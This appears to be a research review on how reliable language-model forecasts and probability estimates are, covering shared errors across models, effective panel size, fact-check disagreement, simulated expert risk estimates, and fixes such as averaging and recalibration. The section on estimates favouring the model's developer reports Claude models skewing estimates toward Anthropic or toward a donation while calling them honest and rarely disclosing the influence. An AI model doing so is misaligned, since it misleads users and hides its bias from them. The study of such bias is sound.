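Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on claims with known answers. Even after they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families helped little. When the researchers used two methods to measure acceptance from the models' internal activity, both models in a same-family pair accepted 8.4% of false claims by one method and 9.8% by the other, compared with 8.9% for mixed pairs by either method.

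A majority vote can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) also found shared errors in historical knowledge, with four models giving the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 questions about the world's writing systems.

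*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) comes closer to forecasting what people will do. It had models predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of something to different users. Two set-ups that differed in the model or the prompt agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as either agreed with the real results. The study also calculated how many independent votes a panel was worth. If n votes have an average correlation of ρ, the usual formula is

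effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With correlations of 0.34 to 0.51 between votes, a panel of 16 was worth only about two independent votes. At 0.34, even a thousand votes would be worth fewer than three. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar figure for a panel of nine models. These figures measure how much the votes repeat each other, not how often they are wrong, so 16 votes from a perfect forecaster would also count as one. The A/B predictions were somewhat more accurate when two panels were both unanimous, so agreement still has some value.

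Asking one model repeatedly doesn't remove an error it shares with other models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. Averaging repeated answers from one model reduced random noise, because the answers varied independently around that model's average. But different models' average errors had a correlation of about 0.65, after limiting the influence of extreme values. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that models from different developers also shared confident mistakes on exam questions more often than chance would explain.

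The evidence from forecasting is less clear. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved questions, and concludes that the three amount to a single forecaster with some noise. The correlation can't establish this, because the models' errors on each question are calculated by subtracting the same outcome from their forecasts. If half the events happen and two people independently pick random forecasts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.86.

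All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is Spiro's better evidence of a shared bias. Across five subjects, their errors also resembled the errors human forecasters made on the same platform before ChatGPT's release. The models may have learned this bias from human writing, but five subjects are too few to establish that.

### Estimates that favour the model's developer

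*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, July 2026) contains the most detailed test of whether an irrelevant detail changes a model's estimate. The paper studies cases in which a model's own values affect its answer against the user's wishes. In one test, the user is considering investing in an AI company and hopes it will be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The user says the investment makes sense only if the AI bubble doesn't pop soon, and asks how likely it is to pop within five years.

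The researchers named six companies in turn and worded the question in three ways. They collected 1,000 answers from each model for every combination, enough to distinguish a small bias from ordinary variation. The company's name should make no difference, because what one user chooses to invest in doesn't affect the chance of a crash.

In the other test, the user quotes a post in which Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, argues that they are not the way to AGI. The post tags one of the six companies. The user asks how likely it is that any company will reach AGI through language models within about a decade.

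The table shows how each estimate changed, in percentage points, when the prompt named the model's own developer instead of one of the other five companies.

| Model | Chance that the AI bubble pops | Chance of AGI through language models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −6.5 | +3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.2 | Similar to Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.3 | Much smaller increase |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | No bias | No bias |
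| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.2 | −3.9 |

The Claude models therefore favoured Anthropic, while Gemini leaned slightly against Google. In the bubble test, all three Claude models gave lower estimates for Anthropic with every wording. Some models may have treated the question as partly about the named company's prospects, which would make the name relevant. This doesn't explain the AGI results, because that question is about any company. But the AGI results depended more on wording, and one wording produced nearly all of Opus 4.6's small increase.

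A single answer doesn't show whether the company's name affected it, so the researchers estimated the share of biased answers from the whole set. In the bubble test, about half of a model's answers about other companies are below their median. If 65% of its answers about its own developer were below that same median, the researchers would count 30% of the answers as biased, because 30% that are all below the median plus half of the other 70% makes 65%. They assumed that the biased answers were the ones with the fullest disclosure, which favours the model.

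Even on this generous assumption, disclosure was poor. In the bubble test, Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest in their reasoning but rarely mentioned that it had affected the estimate. Mentioning the conflict is useful, but users can't tell from it whether the estimate is too high or too low. In the AGI test, the reasoning mostly didn't mention a conflict. Gemini's reasoning about the bubble sometimes discussed Google's prospects, so an attentive reader could have noticed the influence.

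Disclosure also varied widely in a third test, in which the user asked for research to help them decide whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid one at another company. Most models mentioned a possible bias in fewer than 1% of cases. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a conflict of interest in 58% of its reasoning summaries when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 5% when the user already worked there. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of its answers also cited a paper often used to argue that people can make a dull job more interesting, compared with 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. A user who saw only one of these answers would have little reason to suspect a bias.

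Moral preferences had larger effects than company loyalty. The researchers asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that a good cause would receive a donation if the answer fell on one side of a threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an answer on that side about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. Gemini's responses often stated that it was aiming for the donation, while Claude models' responses often described their biased estimates as honest. Adding the instructions from Anthropic's chat app cut the bias in this test by more than half for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The bubble and AGI tests may therefore overstate the bias that users of the app would see, though the researchers didn't check this.

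Betley and colleagues warn against treating their results as a ranking. They developed most of the tasks by testing them on Claude models, which probably makes Claude look worse than its competitors. A model that shows no bias towards its developer may have no preference for it, and its other preferences could still affect its answers. For example, when asked to pick at random between two leisure activities, GPT-5.5 tended to pick the one it had rated higher, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at their highest effort setting showed no such bias.

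### Disagreement about disputed claims

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026) measured how often models disagree about claims that users of Lenz, a fact-checking company, wanted checked. The lead author is Lenz's chief executive, and the company may benefit from results that make a single chatbot look unreliable.

The newest version, from August 2026, covers 1,000 claims. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research could all search the web and had to label each claim True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False or False. Claude Opus 4.8's answers replaced Fable 5's on the 145 claims where Fable 5 gave no usable answer. The table covers the 997 claims with a full set of verdicts.

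| Largest gap between any two verdicts | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One step, such as True and Mostly True | 40% |
| Two steps, such as True and Mixed | 12% |
| Three steps, such as True and Mostly False | 8% |
| True and False | 3% |

The models disagreed on 63% of the claims, but mostly by one step. The 23% figure for gaps of two steps or more is a better guide to real disputes. Some of that disagreement may also be random, because the study ran each model only once per claim. An earlier version of the study found disagreement on 67% of claims, but it used different claims, older models and four labels, so the drop to 63% isn't evidence that models are converging.

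The study compares verdict labels, not probabilities. Two models could both estimate a 70% chance that a claim is accurate and still choose different labels. The claims have no reference verdicts, so the study can't show which model was right or whether the unanimous verdicts were correct.

Models differed by two steps or more on 25% of claims about politics, 13% of those about history and 30% of those about health. Many of the history claims may have been about settled facts, so their lower rate doesn't show that models agree about disputed historical events.

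The models rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 in 76% of answers, so a high score from one model means little. The lowest score in the group was more useful. When every model gave at least 9, large gaps between models occurred on only 3% of claims, compared with 54% when at least one gave 6 or less.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) could measure models' accuracy because it used more than 6,000 claims that the American organisation PolitiFact had already checked. Standard models did poorly, and extra reasoning hardly helped. Web search improved accuracy only moderately, even though PolitiFact's verdicts were online.

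Neither study tests whether a model's estimates about the same conduct depend on who is responsible. Real cases are poorly suited to such a test. If a model gives a higher probability that one government ordered a killing than that another did, the difference may reflect the governments' records. Researchers could instead invent a case file about, say, a firm that sold a faulty product, and ask models how likely it is that the managers knew about the fault. They could then ask again after changing only the firm's nationality or its owner's politics. No published test of this kind seems to compare current models' probabilities about political, historical or corporate conduct.

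### AI risk and AI progress

Human experts on AI risk are scarce and expensive, so researchers have tried simulating them with language models. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, participants found it promising that some simulated estimates correlate strongly with those of real experts. Researchers usually give a model several expert profiles and combine the resulting estimates.

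In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), simulated experts estimated the probabilities in a model of ransomware attacks. Their figures were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. But they were similar to the more conservative experts' figures, so the estimates of total risk may be too low, according to the paper. Small errors in the same direction compound, so if an attack requires five steps and each probability is 10% too low, the estimate for the whole attack is about 41% too low.

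The simulated experts also differed less from each other than the human experts did. This may reflect real agreement, or the profiles may have added little variety, as happened when GPT-4o played thousands of economists. The human estimates of risk rose steadily with task difficulty, but the simulated ones did not always.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) found a difference in the opposite direction when it compared simulated experts with two human panels on how likely someone was to succeed in developing malware with an AI model's help. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked the tasks in the same order as one of the panels, but its estimates were generally higher, with an average difference of 12.8 points. The gap was largest on a task where models gave 51% to 61% and people gave 30% to 39%. The human experts had noted that this task's benchmark record made it look harder than it was, which may explain some of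 the gap.

None of this shows whether the models or the experts were more accurate. Experts also disagree with each other, so a model that matches one group may differ from another. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), simulated estimates closely matched the trends and reasoning of only one of two human groups.

Forecasts of AI progress can be checked sooner, and many have underestimated its speed. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are a set of famous mathematical problems, and AI has since solved at least one. One miss is weak evidence, but Alexander says the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress every year. Some experts dispute that forecasting AI poses a special problem, and one unexpectedly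 fast trend could have caused many of the misses.

People who follow AI closely have made the same mistake. In 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wrote that AI coding had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. Two of its forecasters had estimated that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling every 5.5 months. One shortened this to 4 months and the other to 4.5. Task length grows about 4.5-fold in a year if it doubles every 5.5 months, and 8-fold if it doubles every 4 months.

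Models have an extra disadvantage here because their training text describes AI systems that are already out of date when people ask for a forecast. This can't be the whole explanation, since human forecasters who could follow the news also underestimated progress. Forecasts of simulated epidemics showed that models don't always underestimate fast growth, so raising every forecast of rapid growth would make some of them worse.

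## Which methods make the estimates more reliable?

Averaging several forecasts is the most dependable way to improve a model's estimates, and it doesn't require a record of past performance. Recalibration, which uses the errors in past forecasts to adjust new ones, has helped some systems and harmed others. Adding forecasting advice to the prompt helped one model and made no difference to another. Removing contradictions makes a set of forecasts easier to use, but most of the accuracy gained in the process seems to have other causes.

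### Averaging several forecasts

Suppose a model puts the chance of a strike at 20% on one run and 60% on the next. If the strike happens, the squared errors are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, while the average forecast of 40% has an error of only 0.36. If there is no strike, the figures are 0.20 and 0.16. Averaging saves 0.04 either way. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give the general rule:

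error of the average forecast = average error − disagreement

The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their disagreement, which is the average squared distance between the forecasts and their mean. If each forecast is 0.2 from the mean, the disagreement is 0.2², or 0.04. Because disagreement can't be negative, the average forecast never does worse than the individual forecasts do on average, though it can do worse than the best of them.

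Liptay and colleagues averaged four agents' forecasts on BTF-2, apparently from two runs of Claude Opus 4.6 and one each of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The separate runs scored 0.130, 0.130, 0.141 and 0.152 (lower is better), an average of 0.138. The averaged forecast scored 0.125, which was better than the best single run. It improved on the runs' average score by about 0.013 because the forecasts differed.

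Combining several forecasts from the same model also helps. The AIA Forecaster, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater, has ten agents research each question separately. Alur and colleagues found that averaging the ten forecasts improved the score on ForecastBench questions from 0.1182 for a single agent to 0.1140. Taking the median worked equally well. On a harder set of questions, most of the gain came from the first five runs. Yuan and colleagues got a larger gain with ten runs of GPT-5.1, which improved the score from 0.1517 to 0.1417.

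Extra runs improve an average less when they resemble the forecasts already in it. Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best combination of five forecasts per question on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. The best combination had two forecasts from their own fine-tuned open model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok ranked only third on its own, but leaving it out worsened the combined forecast the most, because its forecasts differed more from the others. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini made it hardly any worse. However, Aitchison and colleagues compared 101 possible combinations on the same 113 questions, so luck probably played a part in which one came first.

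Combining cheaper models can sometimes replace using the best one. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 forecasters from ForecastBench into 16 comparison groups, some of them overlapping. In each group, they looked for pairs of other forecasters that could match the strongest one, using separate questions to decide how much weight each forecaster should get. They found a pair that matched or beat the strongest forecaster in 11 of the 16 groups. They tested about 70 pairs per group, so a few of these pairs may have succeeded by luck. Adding more models to a pair did not consistently help.

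*Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) found that the choice of models can matter more than their number, but that choosing the most dissimilar models did not reliably help. One possible reason is that a forecaster who guesses at random is also very dissimilar to the others. Discussion between models may also work better if they differ. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites a study in which discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model.

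If a prediction market exists, its price can go into the average too. Alur and colleagues tested this on 322 markets about politics, economics and technology, with forecasts at five dates for each. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market 0.111, where lower is better. A mixture with about a third of the weight on the AIA Forecaster scored 0.106, better than the market alone.

### When one run finds what the others miss

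Averaging can dilute a good forecast. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes five runs on whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Their average was 57%, and the answer was no. One run gave 28% because, unlike the other four, it took into account that the site used fixed map images, which someone would have to redraw.

A supervisor, a further model that reads all the forecasts and settles on one, might catch such a clue. Alur and colleagues found that a supervisor did worse than the plain average (0.1168 against 0.1140) when it only read the forecasts and their reasoning, because it gave too much weight to outliers. It did slightly better than the average, at 0.1125, when it could search for facts to settle disagreements and its changes counted only if it was highly confident in them. A similar supervisor in *Agentic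 Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* also did worse than the plain average. A user without time to test a supervisor should probably use the plain average.

### The improved BTF-2 forecaster

FutureSearch's own forecaster scored 0.119 on BTF-2, against 0.130 for the best single agent on the same questions. It cost $1.68 per question, about three times as much as one Opus run. Liptay and colleagues list five methods behind the improvement:

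- averaging several runs of the same agent
- giving agents the forecasts for related questions
- recalibrating forecasts from past calibration curves
- asking a longer-range version of the question first
- finding and correcting biases in the written reasoning.

Liptay and colleagues don't report how much each method contributed, but the plain average of four agents had the same refinement as the improved forecaster (0.081) and would have cost about $1.64. The improved forecaster was therefore no better than the average at separating events that happened from events that didn't. Its remaining lead came almost entirely from calibration (0.002 compared with 0.007). The researchers acknowledge that this advantage may partly reflect tuning to the BTF-2 questions, in which case it would shrink on new ones.

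The improved forecaster's explanations also focused more on how the forecast might be wrong. This was among the three most prominent of ten forecasting habits in 38% of its explanations, compared with under 10% for each single agent. Some of the difference may be due to format, and the comparison doesn't show that asking a model to imagine that its forecast has failed, and to explain why, improves accuracy. The method is still worth trying because it is easy to use.

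### Forecasting advice in the prompt

Training in good forecasting habits improved human forecasters' accuracy by 6–12% in a randomised trial that Liptay and colleagues cite. Adding forecasting tips to models' prompts has had mixed results. When Opus 4.6 did its own research, it scored 0.131 with both a plain request for a forecast and a long prompt full of tips. When Gemini 3.1 Pro worked from supplied research, the same tips improved its score from 0.141 to 0.129 (lower is better).

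The two tests used different models and different research, and either difference could explain the contrast. Opus may already have followed most of the advice, or advice may help more when a model can't look anything up. Gemini's calibration error without the tips was 0.012, the same size as its gain from them, so the tips may have made its percentages more realistic without helping it tell likely events from unlikely ones. Alur and colleagues found that changing the prompt did little to stop their models from hedging, and used recalibration instead.

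### Recalibration

The simplest kind of recalibration multiplies the log-odds of every forecast by a constant. Researchers choose the constant that gives the best score on questions that have already resolved. Constants above 1 move forecasts away from 50%, and constants below 1 move them towards it. The table shows the effect of multiplying by 1.5, and how much this would worsen the expected Brier score if the original forecasts were right.

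| Original forecast | Recalibrated forecast | Cost if the original was right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0.004 |
| 25% | 16% | 0.008 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 78% | 0.007 |
| 90% | 96% | 0.004 |

The correction would improve the score of a 70% forecast by 0.007 if the true chance was 78%, but worsen it by the same amount if the true chance was 70%. That loss is larger than what averaging four agents' forecasts gained over the best single agent on BTF-2. A constant above 1 also worsens any forecast on the wrong side of 50%, such as the Opus agent's 25% for turnout in New York.

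Published results on recalibration are mixed. Recalibrating with a constant of about 1.73, taken from earlier theoretical work, improved the AIA Forecaster's score but worsened that of Yuan and colleagues' GPT-5.1 forecaster. When Alur and colleagues instead fitted the correction on a different set of questions, the AIA Forecaster's score improved only from 0.1140 to 0.1104, a little over half the gain from using the constant. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* found no clear overall gain from recalibrating Gemini 3.1 Pro.

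Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* that Claude Sonnet 4's raw forecasts were overconfident on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. A simple correction, fitted on earlier questions, improved the model's score from 0.146 to 0.129. Moving these forecasts further from 50%, as the AIA Forecaster does with its own, would have made them more overconfident.

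The same team built a more elaborate tool, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator. This small language model reads the question and another model's forecast, then produces a range of possible probabilities, some more plausible than others. The average of that range becomes the new forecast, and the width indicates how uncertain that probability is. A 60% forecast that could easily be 40% or 80% deserves less trust than one that could only be 55% or 65%. A model can't learn the width from outcomes alone, because each event happens only once. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator on how widely human forecasts varied or how much the market price moved.

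The calibrator improved Sonnet 4's score from 0.146 to 0.125, but the simple correction alone provides most of that gain. The simple correction multiplies the log-odds, which leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged, so a model that wrongly ranks one strike as more likely than another will still do so afterwards. The calibrator reads the questions and can change the order, and it became slightly better at separating events that happened from events that didn't.

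The calibrator also did better on unfamiliar questions. On 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a market that had supplied no training questions, the simple correction worsened Qwen3-32B's score from 0.238 to 0.251, while the calibrator improved it to 0.228. Wang (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, found a similar failure over time, when a correction fitted on 2024 questions worsened the score for 2025 forecasts from 0.1846 to 0.1882. Wang's forecasters followed fixed rules and were not language models, but the statistical problem is the same. A correction relies on the forecaster continuing to make the same errors, but a new model, or the same model on a new kind of question, may make different ones.

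### Making forecasts agree with each other

Removing contradictions between forecasts can make some of them less accurate. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts a 40% chance that a candidate will win an election by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance that the candidate will win by at least five. These forecasts can't both be right, because any win by at least five points is also a win by at least one. The smallest change that removes the contradiction sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it less accurate. To know which number to change, somebody has to look at the reasons behind each.

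Yuan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to revise forecasts on related questions together. For each ForecastBench question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions, including the opposite outcome and stricter or looser versions of the event. GPT-5.1 then researched and forecast each one. The Qwen model read all the forecasts and their reasoning before revising the forecasts. Its training aimed to make it accurate, avoid contradictions and keep it fairly close to the original forecasts.

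The table compares this method with several alternatives. The last column covers answers that should sum to 100%, such as those to an inverted pair of questions.

| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Full method, trained without a penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% |
| Full method, with ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
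| Full method, without the written reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest changes that remove all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

The full method made forecasts more accurate and much more consistent, but the consistency doesn't seem to have caused the accuracy. Accuracy was about the same without the penalty for contradictions, and nearly the same without related questions. It fell most when the Qwen model wasn't given the reasoning. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training a model to review the evidence behind several forecasts. When GPT-5.1 revised its own forecasts with instructions to be consistent, but without the earlier reasoning, it removed every contradiction but became less accurate. The full method's lead over a plain average of ten runs could be due to chance.

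FutureSearch's worldview test checks for strict contradictions between forecasts and also for implausible combinations, such as the forecasts that made Austria the near-certain target of any new Russian invasion. Repairing these combinations improved the Brier scores of all nine agents on BTF-3, but only by 0.0003 to 0.0031, and five of the nine gains could be due to chance. The gain was smallest for Claude Opus 5, which needed the fewest repairs, and largest for Claude Sonnet 5, which needed the most. Some of the improvement may come from having a second model review the forecasts, rather than from fixing inconsistencies.

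The test may be more useful for comparing models before any outcomes are known. It separated 26 of the 36 possible pairs of agents, while Brier scores on 1,430 questions separated 22. FutureSearch suggests using it to choose models for questions that nobody can score for decades. That is a reasonable use, but the evidence linking the test to accuracy comes from nine agents and from questions that resolved within weeks or months.

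Forecasts can be perfectly consistent and still wrong if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption. Suppose a model wrongly forecasts a recession. It may also give high probabilities to factory closures, job cuts and lower interest rates, all of which fit together well. If it gives one factory a low chance of closing, for good local reasons, a consistency check may flag that forecast as out of line with the others and raise it. This possibility counts against FutureSearch's argument that it takes effort to produce a coherent story about a world that isn't ours.

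### One question from start to finish

Suppose an analyst at a parts supplier wants to know whether a carmaker will close a plant it has put under review. On 1 December 2026, the analyst asks a model, "Are they going to shut that struggling plant soon?" and gets an estimate of 60%. The table shows the estimate at each step. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | What the analyst does | Estimate |
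|---|---|---|
| Fixed criteria | Counts only a complete end to production by 30 June 2027, not an announcement | 42% |
| Base rate | Adds that 8 of 40 similar plants stopped production within seven months of a review | 34% |
| Neutral wording | Replaces "struggling" with the plant's output and losses, and asks for the probability that production ends | 31% |
| Inverted pair | Also asks, in a new conversation, for the probability that production does not end | 27% |
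| Repeated runs | Asks each version five times, always in a new conversation | 31% |
| Averaging | Takes a second developer's model through the same steps and averages the two | 28% |
| Recalibration | Multiplies the log-odds by 1.2, a constant fitted on past questions | 24% |

The criteria for what counts as a closure make the largest difference, because the carmaker could announce a closure in spring and keep the plant running until autumn. The base rate is 20%, so the analyst should check whether the estimate of 34% is too high. The plant has just lost its biggest order. If such a loss is twice as common at plants that close as at plants that stay open, the odds of closure double from 1:4 to 1:2, which is a probability of 33%, so the estimate looks reasonable.

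In the first inverted pair, the model gives a 31% chance of closure and a 77% chance of no closure. The second answer implies a 23% chance of closure, so the two average 27%. Over five runs of each version, the answers average 35% and 73%. The 73% implies a 27% chance of closure, so the combined estimate is 31%, and the first pair was four points low by chance. The second model's estimate, after the same steps, is 25%, and the two models average 28%.

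The analyst can justify the last step only with a record of earlier questions that went through the same process. Here, the averages for 300 such questions were slightly too close to 50%. Without that record, the analyst should stop at 28%. Using another system's constant of 1.5 would give 20%, which is eight points too low if 28% was right.
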